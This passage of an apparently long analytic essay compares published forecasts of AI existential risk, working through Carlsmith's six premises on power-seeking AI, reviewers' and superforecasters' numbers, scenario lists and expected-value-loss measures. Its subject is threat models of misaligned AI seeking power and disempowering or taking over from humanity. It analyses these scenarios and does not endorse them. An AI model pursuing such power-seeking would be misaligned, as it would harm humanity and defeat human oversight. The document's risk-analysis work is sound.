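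In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to above 10% without giving new probabilities for the premises. Earlier arrival of advanced AI can't fully explain the increase, because even complete certainty about feasibility would raise the product of the premises' probabilities only to 7.9%. He must also have become more worried about a later step, or about routes to catastrophe that the premises don't cover. In October 2023 he wrote that the superforecasters' much lower estimates had influenced him somewhat, but not heavily.

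He published a version of the same six-step argument in 2025. Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) restates its premises as unconditional claims. That works for debating whether each premise is true, but multiplying their probabilities no longer gives the overall probability of catastrophe. On the 2021 numbers, the unconditional probability of disempowerment is 5.4%, which already accounts for uncertainty about the earlier steps. Multiplying the six figures in the table's last column would count that uncertainty repeatedly and give about 0.003% instead of 5.1%.

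### Reviewers who used the same steps

Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith's employer, solicited the reviews collected in *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. In its form for reviewers, *Alignment report reviewer questions*, it asked for rough probabilities and acknowledged that the claims were imprecise. Open Philanthropy also recommended a $231,000 contract with the forecasting company Good Judgment, whose 21 superforecasters completed nearly the same survey. They first answered alone, then discussed the questions as a team. Their row below shows the medians from the final round in May 2023.

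| | Feasibility | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | Harmful power-seeking | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Product | Own overall figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 80% | 90% | 58% | 25% | 5% | 40% | 0.2% | 1% |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| David Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | None given | 1.7% | 2% |
| Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5.1% | 5% |
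| Eli Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% | 30% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 44% | 65% |

Since each total is a product, the ratio between two totals is the product of the ratios for the separate premises. Lifland's total is 74 times that of Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher:

2.17 × 1.13 × 5 × 1.8 × 2.67 × 1.27 ≈ 74.

The factor of 5 comes from alignment difficulty and the 2.67 from disempowerment. Feasibility contributes a factor of 2.17, so even if both men knew that such systems would be feasible by 2070, their estimates would still differ by a factor of 34. Garfinkel thought it might be easy in practice to select for AI that doesn't seek power. He also doubted the report's claim, at least as stated, that agents with very different goals would all have reason to seek power.

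The superforecasters disagree with Carlsmith mainly at a different step, disempowerment. They were more pessimistic than he was about the first three premises, and their product after four is 10%, not far below his 14%. But they gave disempowerment only 5%, while he gave it 40%, apparently because they expected humanity to contain nearly every trillion-dollar failure. They also gave only 40% to the premise that permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, which he considers largely a question of ethics. Without that premise, their estimate for disempowerment is 0.5% and his is 5.4%.

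Multiplying the superforecasters' medians gives 0.2%, but their median overall answer was 1%. The forecasters may still have been consistent, because multiplying medians doesn't generally give the median of the products. The gap with Carlsmith is a factor of five using the overall answers and 25 using the products. The overall answers are the better measure of the disagreement, but comparing the premises still helps explain it.

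Nate Soares answered a shorter version from the report's appendix, which has three premises:

| | Feasibility | Alignment difficulty | Deployed systems cause an existential catastrophe | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | 65% | 35% | 20% | 5% |
| Soares | 85% | 95% | 95% | 77% |

The last premise accounts for most of this gap, with a ratio of 4.75, compared with 2.7 for alignment difficulty and 1.3 for feasibility. The Alignment Newsletter (2021) explains that Soares doesn't expect misaligned AI to do trillions of dollars of damage without also causing an existential catastrophe, because only a narrow range of capabilities would allow the first without the second. He therefore sees harmful power-seeking and disempowerment as almost one event. Fitting his view to the six premises would require a probability for an intermediate stage that he thinks probably won't occur.

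The safety researcher Rohin Shah, who writes the Alignment Newsletter, put his own numbers into Carlsmith's argument and got 3%. He then decided that he had underestimated harmful power-seeking and revised the total to about 4%, which means raising that premise by roughly a third. He says he is more optimistic than Carlsmith about possible remedies, but he published only the total, so readers can't locate the remaining difference more exactly. His answer is still useful because he chose his numbers before seeing Carlsmith's, which might have anchored him.

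### When equal totals hide different views

Wallace, a philosopher, and an anonymous software engineer both gave an overall figure of 2%. Wallace thought such systems had only a 10% chance of being feasible by 2070, but his other answers imply a 17% chance of disempowerment if they were, compared with Carlsmith's 8%. His overall estimate for 2070 is therefore lower than Carlsmith's, but his estimate given feasibility is about twice as high. The engineer thought the systems had a 90% chance of being feasible but expected people to fix problems after early warnings, which leaves about a 2.5% chance of catastrophe if the systems are feasible. If somebody built such a system tomorrow, the two reviewers' overall estimates would probably move far apart.

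Reviewers can also apply the same doubt to different premises. One may expect an effective response before the first trillion dollars of damage, and another may expect it afterward. The engineer gave harmful power-seeking a 10% chance, and disempowerment a 90% chance if that happened. Garfinkel gave 50% and 30%. Multiplying the two premises gives 9% for the engineer and 15% for Garfinkel, a smaller gap than on either premise alone. Adjacent steps are therefore often easier to compare after multiplying their probabilities.

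A forecaster can also count the same doubt twice. Thorstad argues that wanting some power is very different from wanting it enough to disempower humanity permanently, just as most people want money but few would rob a bank to get it. In his earlier review of the report, he gave alignment difficulty 0.1% and disempowerment 0.5%, and his total came to 0.00002%, or about one in five million. He may well have had separate reasons for the two low figures, since he also doubted that any disempowerment would be permanent. But if a forecaster's only reason for both were that AI won't want power badly enough, most of that reason would no longer apply at the disempowerment step, which assumes that AI has already sought power and done enormous damage.

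Forecasters may interpret the same wording differently. One superforecaster gave two forecasts because "strategic awareness" could mean two things, and Carlsmith averaged them for the published spreadsheet. An anonymous computer scientist assigned a probability far below 0.1% to the premise that disempowerment would be a catastrophe, which the spreadsheet marks as a possible misreading.

### Whether the chain pulls totals down

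Soares and Lifland both think that a long list of necessary steps leads people to underestimate the overall probability. Forecasters are reluctant to give any single step a very high probability, and every extra step lowers the product. A forecaster who never gives a step more than 90% can't get above 53% with six steps, but could get 73% with three. Lifland adds that listing the steps this way makes people picture one AI system or a few, when safety may require that no developer anywhere ever releases a dangerous one.

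Carlsmith replies that using fewer premises can hide how many things have to go wrong. His three-premise version also gives 5%, though he admits this is a weak check because he was already used to the six-premise version. He didn't believe cases outside his premises made up more than about half of the risk.

The bias from multiplying step probabilities distorts comparisons most when one person's total is a product and another's is a direct guess. Kokotajlo's probabilities for the premises multiply to 44%, but his stated overall figure is 65%. That 65% is 13 times Carlsmith's 5%, which is itself a product, while the 44% is less than 9 times as large. People who use the same chain of premises may share some of the bias, but it doesn't cancel completely, because reluctance to put any premise above 90% lowers the estimates of the most worried people more than anyone else's.

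### Similar chains with different steps

Hadshar's *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) breaks the same basic argument into preconditions, misalignment, power-seeking and existential consequences. Her existential consequences cover Carlsmith's disempowerment and catastrophe steps. Her preconditions resemble his three properties, but she asks whether AI knows that it is an AI in training or in use, instead of whether it understands the benefits of power. She has no step for incentives.

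The two breakdowns are easiest to confuse at the misalignment step. Hadshar's step requires only that some capable systems develop goals that differ from human goals, while Carlsmith's requires that safe systems be much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive. Hadshar assigns no probabilities, but a forecaster could consistently give 95% to her step and 40% to Carlsmith's. Using the 95% in Carlsmith's chain would more than double the result.

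### Wildeford's scenarios

Instead of multiplying steps, the forecaster Peter Wildeford divided the possible futures up to 2100 into 13 scenarios. The page where AI Impacts sets out this list counts five of them as existential risk from AI:

- 13%: an unaligned rogue AI takes control of the world as a single dominant power;
- 7%: AI broadly shares human values, but people cause an existential catastrophe by abusing animals or digital minds;
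- 4%: a group of humans takes over the world using AI;
- 1%: an unaligned rogue AI causes complete human extinction;
- 0.2%: a group of humans takes over using AI and causes extinction in the process.

The sum is 25.2%. These probabilities can be added because the scenarios are meant to be mutually exclusive, and all 13 total about 100%. AI Impacts also lists an overall figure of 22% for Wildeford and notes that he had updated his estimate since publishing the breakdown.

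Only the two scenarios with an unaligned rogue AI, which total 14%, match what Carlsmith's total covers. The other 11.2 points come from causes he leaves out. Comparing 25% with his 5% therefore makes the disagreement look much larger than comparing 14% with 5%, or with the 8% his estimate reaches by 2100 if the hazard stays constant.

Wildeford gives 22% to a future without very capable AI this century. His scenarios that mention such AI total about 78%, which is the closest match on his list to Carlsmith's 65% for feasibility. Dividing Wildeford's 14% for a rogue AI catastrophe by 78% gives an 18% chance of one if very capable AI arrives, compared with Carlsmith's 7.9%. However, their deadlines are 30 years apart, and they describe the AI differently.

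The premises in between have no counterpart in Wildeford's list. A future in which misaligned AI does $2 trillion of damage before people bring it under control would probably fall under one of his scenarios with aligned AI and no catastrophe. The list doesn't show how much of those scenarios' probability comes from such narrow escapes, so it can't give a probability for harmful power-seeking or for containing it. Unlike Carlsmith's chain, it does give a probability of extinction, which makes up only 1.2 of the 25.2 percentage points. Read literally, Wildeford's extinction figure is less than half the XPT experts' 3%, which a reader comparing their 3% with his overall 25% would be likely to miss.

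### Freitas-Groff's reference classes

A reference class is a set of past events that resemble the one being forecast, and its record can provide a starting point. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, the economist Freitas-Groff collects several for superhuman AI, including the arrival of unusually intelligent species, earlier inventions that seemed threatening, and product defects. Depending on how he combines them, the average chance of human extinction by 2070 is between 0.03% and 4%. The figures for individual classes vary widely. His weighted average is about 7% for the share of species driven extinct by a newly intelligent one, but 0.005% for known threats to humanity, such as asteroids.

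Freitas-Groff also estimates that AI would control about 16–26% of the resources now available to humans. This figure is mostly an expected share rather than a probability of takeover, although some of its inputs are probabilities, such as the chance that a major invention transforms society. An AI certain to control a fifth of the world's resources and an AI with a one in five chance of controlling all of them would both give 20%, but only the second would satisfy Carlsmith's disempowerment premise. Freitas-Groff acknowledges that using an expected share is quite a different way of thinking about control.

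He expects existential risk, including permanent disempowerment, to fall between the extinction range and the control range. If extinction counts as existential, existential risk must be at least as high as extinction risk. The upper limit depends on how much AI must control before humanity is disempowered. If AI's expected share of resources is 20%, the chance of disempowerment is at most 20% when AI needs practically everything, and at most 20/60, or 33%, when 60% of resources is enough.

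The summary refers to extinction by 2070, but the method estimates the risk during the first fifty years of superhuman AI. These periods match only if such AI is arriving roughly now. The estimates effectively assume that it arrives, so they are closer in kind to Carlsmith's 7.9% than to his 5%.

| Quantity | Carlsmith, by 2070 | Wildeford, by 2100 | Freitas-Groff, about fifty years |
|---|---|---|---|
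| The relevant AI becomes available | 65% | About 78% | Assumed |
| Incentives and alignment difficulty | 80% and 40% | No counterpart | No counterpart |
| Over $1 trillion of damage from power-seeking AI | 14% | No counterpart | No counterpart |
| Existential catastrophe from misaligned AI | 5% | 14% | Between the two rows below |
| AI's expected share of resources | No counterpart | No counterpart | 16–26% |
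| Extinction from AI | No counterpart | 1.2% | 0.03–4% |

No row contains three separate estimates of the same quantity. Wildeford's and Freitas-Groff's estimates match best on extinction, where Wildeford's 1.2% is well within Freitas-Groff's range. But that range is so wide that it also includes the XPT superforecasters' 0.38% and the experts' 3%.

### The 14% beside a tenth of humanity

Hadshar lists a 14% estimate from Carlsmith alongside the XPT forecasts for the death of a tenth of humanity. That 14% is the product of the probabilities Carlsmith gives his first four premises. The XPT medians by 2100 were 2.13% among superforecasters and 12% among experts, so a reader could easily conclude that Carlsmith was more worried about mass death than either group and expected it sooner.

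But Carlsmith's premise requires only a trillion dollars in damage, which is a much lower bar. He cites costs of about $160 billion for Hurricane Katrina and $770 billion for the Chernobyl disaster, so a trillion dollars is about six times the Katrina figure. The damage can also come from many separate incidents in which nobody dies.

The 14% does set a rough upper limit. If power-seeking AI killed a tenth of humanity, it would certainly do more than $1 trillion of damage, so on Carlsmith's numbers such an event can't be more than 14% likely through his six-premise route. To get an actual estimate, we need the share of these trillion-dollar disasters that kill so many people. Suppose every case of disempowerment does, along with one in ten of the disasters that humanity contains. The result is

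5.4% + (8.1% × 10%) ≈ 6%.

If only half of the disempowerments and none of the contained disasters are that deadly, Carlsmith's figure falls to 2.7%. Interpolating between the XPT experts' forecasts for 2050 and 2100 with a constant hazard gives about 8% for 2070. On either assumption, Carlsmith's figure drops from above the experts' figure to below it. That doesn't show that he was less worried than they were, because they also counted deaths from people misusing AI.

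Superforecasters' estimates allow a rough comparison of the two events. The Good Judgment panel's medians imply a 10% chance of a trillion-dollar failure by 2070, while the XPT superforecasters gave a 2.13% chance of AI killing a tenth of humanity by 2100. The first figure is about five times the second despite covering 30 fewer years, though the panels were different and the 10% is a product of medians. Carlsmith's 14% is best compared with the Good Judgment panel's 10%, since both are estimates for his question about financial damage and neither specifies a death toll.

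## Expected fraction of future value lost as a common measure

Wildeford's 25% adds together a world ruled by a rogue AI, a world ruled by a small group of people and a world in which people abuse digital minds. Each scenario either counts as existential or doesn't, so the total treats them all as equally bad. Another way to combine such different outcomes is to estimate how bad each one is. The forecaster divides the future into outcomes that can't happen together, gives each a probability p, and estimates the share of attainable value that it would destroy. The average is the expected fraction of future value lost:

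L = p₁ × loss₁ + p₂ × loss₂ + … + pₙ × lossₙ.

For example, a 10% chance of extinction (a loss of 100%) and a 20% chance of a dictatorship that halves the future's value give L = 10% + 10% = 20%.

Nobody can observe the value of a future, so the losses need a definition too. MacAskill's essay series *Better Futures* (2025), partly written with Fin Moorhouse, defines amounts of value through gambles. Suppose someone has no preference between a guaranteed future in which AIs rule and people live comfortably, and a gamble with a 30% chance of an excellent future and a 70% chance of extinction. The guaranteed future is then worth 30% of the excellent one, so its loss is 70%. But on some moral views, certain futures can't be ranked against each other, so people who hold those views have no single loss to report.

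### From a definition to an average

The reasoning behind L is close to the definition of existential catastrophe in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015), which is an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value. Cotton-Barratt and Ord were dissatisfied with Bostrom's definition, which requires a permanent loss, because of cases like a totalitarian regime that takes over the world and leaves humanity only a slight chance of escape. If people do escape, the takeover doesn't meet Bostrom's definition, even though it was exactly the sort of event they should have tried to prevent.

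A definition based on expected value handles this case better. If the chance of escape is 10% and escaping would restore everything, the takeover destroys 90% of expected value, and a later event that rules out escape destroys the rest. Cotton-Barratt and Ord would count both events as existential catastrophes. If people escape instead, expected value rises sharply, which Cotton-Barratt and Ord call an "existential eucatastrophe". Under this definition, a forecaster's probability of existential catastrophe can be higher than her expected loss. If she gives such a regime a 50% chance and expects no other loss of value, her probability of existential catastrophe is 50% and her expected loss is 45%.

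Greaves compares this approach with several rivals. If a catastrophe is defined by the value an event actually destroys, helping a stranger across the road could count as one, which seems odd, because it could affect who is born and, through a long chain of accidents, lead to a dictatorship a century later. Defining catastrophe by lost potential also has problems. If "potential" means the best future that is still possible, a dictatorship with a 1% chance of escape leaves it intact. If it means the value to expect when humanity acts as well as it can, the definition leaves out many of the dictatorships people worry about, because their danger arises when humanity acts badly. She concludes that "potential" is useful only when it amounts to expected value. She prefers to define a catastrophe as the permanent loss of a large fraction of humanity's expected value, where "large" might mean 90%,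 though she would also find 50% reasonable.

L doesn't need the threshold that both definitions still require. An event that destroys 40% of the future's value adds 40% of its probability to L, so nobody has to decide whether it qualifies as existential. *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions* makes the related complaint that the usual vocabulary has drawn people away from expected-value analysis.

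In 2019, Christiano was already reasoning about the fraction of future value lost. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, he was relatively optimistic partly because any given problem should start with a low probability of reducing the future's expected value by 10%. A hundred independent problems, each causing a 10% loss, would leave only 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.003%, of the value.

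In a later interview with Filan (2021), Christiano said he drew no sharp line between drastic and moderate losses and often thought about the expected fraction of humanity's potential that is lost. He guessed that the risk of failing to align AI makes the future 10% or 20% worse in expectation, a figure that does not assume failure. If people failed as badly as possible, he would expect a loss close to 100%, though the outcome would probably not be quite as bad as a barren Earth.

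### Two answers from one forecast

Christiano's 2023 list gives probabilities for three non-overlapping kinds of irreversible damage, but doesn't estimate what fraction of the future's value each would destroy. Two people could accept all his probabilities and still disagree about the losses. One might think that most of the future's value lies in distant galaxies and that AIs that seized power would use them badly. The other might care more about how people's lives go, and expect many takeovers to leave people fairly comfortable.

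| Outcome | Probability | Mia's loss | Adds to L | Tom's loss | Adds to L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% | 90% | 19.8% | 50% | 11% |
| Mass death without a takeover | 9% | 100% | 9% | 100% | 9% |
| Other irreversible damage | 15% | 50% | 7.5% | 20% | 3% |
| None of these | 54% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Total | 100% | | 36.3% | | 23% |

Mia's and Tom's totals differ by 13 percentage points even though they agree on every probability. Both also assume that civilisation never recovers from the mass deaths, which by Christiano's definition kill more than half of humanity but not necessarily everyone. If civilisation fully recovered in a third of those cases, each total would fall by 3 points.

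Takeover adds 19.8 percentage points to Mia's expected loss and 11 to Tom's, close to the two ends of Christiano's 2021 range of 10–20% for failure to align AI. Dividing that range by his 2023 takeover probability of 22% implies that a takeover would destroy 45–91% of future value. This is only a rough inference, because he may have changed his mind and the two events aren't quite the same. But it shows how little we can infer from his 2021 figure about how bad he thought a takeover would be.

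Some limits on L hold whatever people value, as long as no future is worse than extinction. Christiano's probabilities imply that L is at most 46%, its value if all three outcomes are total losses. If the mass deaths are total losses, L is at least 9%.

### How much loss is "drastic"?

Bensinger asked survey respondents for the probability that the future's overall value will be "drastically less than it could have been". One reader couldn't tell whether this meant a relative or an absolute loss. A future 99.9% as good as it could have been has lost almost nothing in relative terms, but 0.1% of an astronomically valuable future is still an enormous amount. Bostrom calculated that, for a utilitarian, cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth delaying the settlement of space by more than 10 million years. By that estimate, a century's delay would lose at most 0.00001%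 of the future's value, which could still be more worthwhile lives than humanity has ever produced.

Bensinger answered that he meant a relative loss. He would count losing 10% of all reachable galaxies as an existential catastrophe, but not losing one galaxy. The reader replied that some people would consider keeping 90% of the value practically a victory. Another participant noted that Ord reserves "existential catastrophe" for losses that leave humanity with hardly any of its potential. Bensinger accepted that his usage was unusual, but found it odd to say that losing 40% of the future isn't an existential catastrophe. He said he had needed to distinguish a 40% loss from a 0.4% loss more often than from a 90% loss.

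A participant in the later LessWrong debate about the word "doom" usually applied it only to losses of more than 99.999% of future value, so that extremely good futures would not count as catastrophes.

The threshold can matter a great deal. These are the probabilities of a "drastic" loss that Mia and Tom would report:

| Loss that counts as drastic | Mia | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10% | 46% | 46% |
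| At least 50% | 46% | 31% |
| At least 90% | 31% | 9% |
| More than 99.999% | 9% | 9% |
| *Expected loss, with no threshold* | *36%* | *23%* |

Bensinger left the threshold vague partly because he expected it not to matter. If failures with AGI almost always destroy at least 98% of the future's value, thresholds of 50% and 80% give the same answer. That assumption is reasonable for someone who thinks AI takeovers leave nothing worthwhile, but not for Tom. One of Bensinger's respondents wasn't sure whether the question covered a great future that could have been far better, and answered 20% as a compromise.

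The reader who had asked about relative and absolute losses suggested stating a percentage, or asking directly for the expected fraction of value lost. Bensinger agreed that he would probably include a number if he ran the survey again.

Even a precise threshold question gives only limits on the average. Let P be the probability of losing at least a share t. Every case that reaches the threshold loses between t and 100%, and every other case loses between nothing and t, so

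P × t ≤ L ≤ P + (1 − P) × t.

For a respondent who answered 30% with a 10% threshold in mind, L is between 3% and 37%. If the threshold was 90%, L is between 27% and 93%. Deriving narrower ranges from Bensinger's results would require more information about what the respondents expected.

### AI successors and people alive today

An obvious objection to L is that people value AI successors very differently. Greaves thinks that even AIs with no experiences could replace humans without a catastrophe, if they created many other beings whose lives went well. But MacAskill points out that some moral views give human values special importance. On those views, a society that gave digital beings the vote could lose almost everything worthwhile, because those beings might soon outnumber humans and run it.

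The measure also depends on whose potential counts. *Are existential risks just about humanity* distinguishes the potential of humanity and its descendants from the potential for value in the universe as a whole. If AIs that seize power don't count as humanity's descendants, their achievements might be valuable without reducing humanity's loss.

If Mia's other losses stay the same, raising her loss for takeover from 0% to 100% raises L from 16.5% to 38.5%. The best reply is that people disagreed about how much value a takeover would destroy before anybody calculated L. Two people who both give takeover a 22% probability may think they agree about how worried to be, and asking each of them for a loss shows whether they do. Someone who is unsure of the loss can average the possibilities. If she thinks the AIs' civilisation is equally likely to be worth as much as ours or nothing, she can use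 a loss of 50%.

The loss is harder to estimate when people can't tell whether they have lost anything. In the interview with Filan, Christiano worried that AI could change how people talk to each other and what they come to want. If that process went wrong, people would by then be happy with the result. He said that if a world with AI and a world without it reached different views about what is good, he wouldn't know which was right. Some of his 15% for other irreversible damage probably covers cases like this, and nobody can say with much confidence how much value would be lost in them.

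Other people care mainly about those alive today, and object that L gives too much weight to galaxies and too little to deaths. They can define the loss differently. Christiano estimated that, on average, about 20% of humanity would die, so for someone who counts only those deaths, L is about 20%, and a takeover that kills no one adds nothing to it. Discounting the future has a similar effect. If each year counts for 1% less than the one before and life is equally good throughout, the next century makes up 63% of all the value, and settling other galaxies millions of years from now hardly matters.

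Changing the losses doesn't help people who think human extinction wouldn't be bad at all. The reason is clearest in Greaves's formula, where an event C is an existential catastrophe if

E[V] − E[V given C] > α × (E[V] − E[V given extinction now]).

Here V is the value of the future, E[V] is its expected value, and α is the large fraction, such as 90%. The bracket is the value that would be lost if humanity went extinct immediately and painlessly, and the loss from C has to exceed α times that amount. But someone who gives strong priority to preventing suffering, or who thinks the harm humans do to other animals outweighs humanity's value, may consider the bracket zero or negative, which would make a fraction of it useless as a measure. Greaves says these people would need a different benchmark, but leaves open what it should be.

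### Best attainable or expected future

The loss from an event can be expressed as a share of either the best future humanity could attain or the expected value of its future. Cotton-Barratt and Ord prefer expected value because measuring against the best outcome would make every missed opportunity a catastrophe. For example, a planet where life could have arisen but never did would count as having suffered an existential catastrophe lasting billions of years.

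Their baseline works for classifying a single event, but it can't be used unchanged for L. The current expected value is an average over good and bad futures, so the gains and losses around it cancel, and every forecaster's expected loss would be zero. Suppose there is a 50% chance of extinction, worth 0, and a 50% chance of a future worth 100. The expected value is 50, so extinction would be a loss of 50 and survival a gain of 50, which average to zero. The baseline for L must instead be the expected value *if no catastrophe happens*.

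That figure may be well below the best attainable. Suppose the best attainable future is worth 100, and Mia expects a future without catastrophe to be worth 40 on average. She expects a takeover to leave 4, mass death 0 and other damage 20. Measured against 40, her losses are still 90%, 100% and 50%, so L is still 36%. Measured against 100, they are 96%, 100% and 80%, and futures without a catastrophe lose 60% on average. L rises to 75%, although her beliefs about AI have not changed.

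Even with a baseline chosen, the calculation can overstate how much value preventing takeovers would recover. MacAskill notes that a world that needs saving from a catastrophe is more likely than others to be badly coordinated, so its future would probably be worse than average even if somebody saved it. Suppose the worlds that suffer takeovers would otherwise have had futures worth 60% of the usual value. If takeovers leave 10%, preventing them all would recover 22% × (60% − 10%) = 11% of the usual value, not the 19.8% in Mia's calculation.

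Greaves separates evidence from causes in a similar way. If people discover that the dictatorship they live under can never be overthrown, the discovery lowers the future's expected value but does not itself destroy any value. She therefore prefers to ask what an event would cause rather than what it would reveal. For L, this means comparing a world after a takeover with the same world without one.

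### If good futures also fall short

The baseline matters most if surviving usually leads to a future that is far from the best. MacAskill and Trammell (2025), in *The basic case for better futures*, approximate the future's expected value as the product of two numbers:

- Surviving is the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century.
- Flourishing is the expected value of the future if humanity does avoid it.

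MacAskill illustrates this with 80% for Surviving and 10% for Flourishing, which he says are close to his own views. The 10% is a share of the "best feasible future", one so good that he would expect only a 0.01% chance of anything better. The product is 8%, so L measured against the best feasible future is 92%. Preventing every catastrophe would raise the product to 10% and lower L by 2 percentage points. Making every surviving future as good as possible would raise the product to 80% and lower L by 72 points, 36 times as much.

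This makes the best feasible future a poor baseline for comparing estimates of AI risk. Suppose one forecaster gives catastrophe a 1% chance and another gives it 20%, and both put Flourishing at 10%. Their L values are 90.1% and 92%, so a twentyfold disagreement about catastrophe changes L by less than two percentage points. If both put the risk at 20% but one puts Flourishing at 20%, the values are 84% and 92%. With this baseline, L depends more on how well people expect the future to go without a catastrophe than on how dangerous they think AI is.

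MacAskill and Moorhouse use a "common-sense utopia" to explain why Flourishing might be so low. In it, a hundred billion people at a time live wonderfully happy lives, free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others, on an Earth with its natural environment restored. This world could still miss most of the value that was possible. If more flourishing lives make a future better, people who stay near the Sun give up nearly all the lives a galaxy could have held. If society treats digital minds as property, those minds might be far worse off than they could have been. A future full of blissful machines could be almost worthless if friendship and knowledge matter more than pleasant experiences.

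They suggest treating the future's value as the product of many such factors, so one very low factor can ruin a future that does well on all the others. Five independent factors that each average 50% give an expected value of about 3%. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* argues that hundreds of factors could leave the average future with as little as 10⁻²⁰ of the value of a near-best one. Improving surviving futures would then be astronomically more important than preventing catastrophes.

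Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), the next essay in MacAskill's series, argues that people may still be likely to hit a narrow target if they aim for it. Very few arrangements of metal can fly, but aircraft are common because people set out to build them. Future societies might likewise aim for an excellent future. The factors may also not be independent, since a society wise enough to treat digital minds well would probably make other good decisions. The 10% figure is therefore a serious possibility but not settled, and anyone who uses it in L needs to defend it separately from the forecast about AI.

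A low value for Flourishing would also weaken Christiano's argument that few problems can each remove 10% of the future's value. This argument depends on much of the value surviving. If only 10% survives, about 22 independent problems could each have removed that share, since 0.9²² is just under 10%. Christiano described failure to align AI as a minority of the ways humanity falls short of its potential.

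An L close to 100% also doesn't have to mean a future that anyone would call doom. In *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, a commenter cautions that a future with a tiny fraction of the best feasible value can sound barren when it isn't. Even our own world with all the harm and pain removed might have only a tiny fraction of that value.

With Mia's losses, the two-number model gives a loss of 38.5%, compared with 36.3% from a full calculation of L, because the model counts the tenth of value that remains after a takeover as zero. Takeover and mass death lower Surviving to 69%. Other irreversible damage leaves half of the future's value, so it counts as survival and lowers Flourishing to 89% of her no-catastrophe baseline. The product is about 61.5%. The approximation is close enough, but the label "Surviving" could mislead people, since it would include a permanent dystopia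 half as good as a normal future.

### Futures worse than extinction

MacAskill's series mostly leaves aside futures that are worse than nothing. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* calls it a major mistake to use factors that run only from zero to one, because people could easily produce a future of negative value. Certain extinction would be preferable to such a future, so the loss exceeds 100%.

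A future as bad as the baseline future is good has a loss of 200%, so a 1% chance of it adds 2 points to L. It adds more if suffering counts for more than happiness. MacAskill reports that his draft work on moral uncertainty gives bad things about 4 to 10 times as much weight as good ones. Under those weights, a future with as much suffering as the baseline has happiness would have a loss of 500% to 1,100%, so a 1% chance of it would add 5 to 11 points. The upper figure is more than the 9 points that Mia and Tom assign to mass death.

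Christiano's probabilities then no longer limit L to 46%. His 2023 list puts the society in *1984* and one that tortures people as efficiently as possible in the same 15%. A reader of the list pointed out the enormous difference between the two and asked what kinds of dystopia he had in mind.

This is a practical problem for L, but also an advantage. A threshold question would count a world of torture and a painless extinction equally, while L can reflect how much worse the world of torture is. The problem is that L may depend mostly on outcomes with very small probabilities, which forecasters find especially hard to estimate. Reporting the contribution from such futures separately would at least let readers see how much the other outcomes contribute.

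Greaves describes an unrealistic case in which a sadist creates and tortures an astronomical number of people this century, more than would be expected to live after 2200, and then everything returns to normal. This could be as bad as extinction in expected value, and L would count it in full. She suggests that a definition might exclude it by requiring a permanent loss, because the catastrophes people worry about lower the value of the whole future.

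### Comparing forecasts with different losses

Whether L makes estimates comparable depends on what forecasters publish along with it. Here are Christiano's probabilities next to those of two imaginary forecasters, Ravi and Ines:

| Forecaster | AI takeover | Mass death without a takeover | Other damage | L with Mia's losses | L with Tom's losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | 22% | 9% | 15% | 36.3% | 23% |
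| Ravi | 5% | 1% | 10% | 10.5% | 5.5% |
| Ines | 5% | 25% | 5% | 32% | 28.5% |

Ravi gives every outcome a lower probability than Christiano does, so his L is lower if we apply the same losses to both and none is negative. This means we can tell that Ravi is less worried without settling what an AI civilisation is worth. The ratio of Christiano's L to Ravi's is also fairly steady, at 3.5 with Mia's losses and 4.2 with Tom's, even though the totals change a lot.

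Ines considers takeover less likely than Christiano does but expects many more deaths from other causes. Her forecast gives a lower L than his with Mia's losses and a higher L with Tom's. Even when L is used to compare them, who is more pessimistic overall depends on a judgement about which outcomes are worse.

Publishing L without the probabilities and losses behind it can make comparison harder. Someone who gives extinction a 23% probability and expects no other trouble would have the same L as Tom but disagree with him about nearly everything that might happen. If both published their probabilities, a reader could apply the same losses to each, and any remaining difference would come from the forecasts. A reader can't do this with Christiano's 10–20% from 2021, because he gave no separate probabilities for the worst failures and for milder ones.

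## Putting published estimates on one scale

Several people have gathered published estimates of AI catastrophe into a single list or table, usually with a note that the forecasters were answering different questions. Few of them converted the figures to one scale, because that takes assumptions the forecasters never made.

### How compilers have handled the differences

Michael Aird started a public database of existential risk estimates in April 2020. Writing as MichaelA in *Database of existential risk estimates* (2020), he worried that many people, himself included, had made career decisions partly because of the informal 2008 Oxford survey, which by one later account had only 13 participants. He hoped a wide selection of figures would keep readers from anchoring on any one of them.

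Aird (2020) converted every estimate into a percentage and kept the original form beside it where it differed. He sorted the estimates by hazard and put most of the conditional ones on a separate sheet. He flagged differences in deadline and endpoint but did not adjust for them. He listed nine estimates for AI in one column. They include Ord's 10% for existential catastrophe by 2120, the Oxford survey's 5% for extinction by 2100, and Christiano's 10% for the expected loss of future value, which isn't the probability of any event.

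Aird was cautious about turning words into numbers. A reader suggested adding a remark by the physicist Frank Tipler, who had said he now thought humans would be wiped out this century. Aird added the quotation but left the estimate blank because he couldn't tell whether Tipler meant a chance above 50%, or whether Tipler meant extinction at all.

An unsigned copy of the 2020 database goes further and converts several estimates of risk from all causes, but not the AI estimates, to a period of one century by assuming a constant hazard. The philosopher John Leslie's 30% over five centuries becomes 6.9%, and Martin Rees's 50% over 97 years becomes 51%. The copy then averages eight such figures and gets 18.2%. This average mixes endpoints, because Rees was writing about the survival of our present civilisation, not of the species. Without his figure, the average is 13.5%.

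In 2021 Aird compared Bensinger's survey of AI safety researchers with about 15 earlier estimates, and ranked it roughly fourth highest. He warned that most of the estimates weren't directly comparable and that he would mostly compare them anyway. He judged ten of them to be notably lower than the survey and attached a caveat to five:

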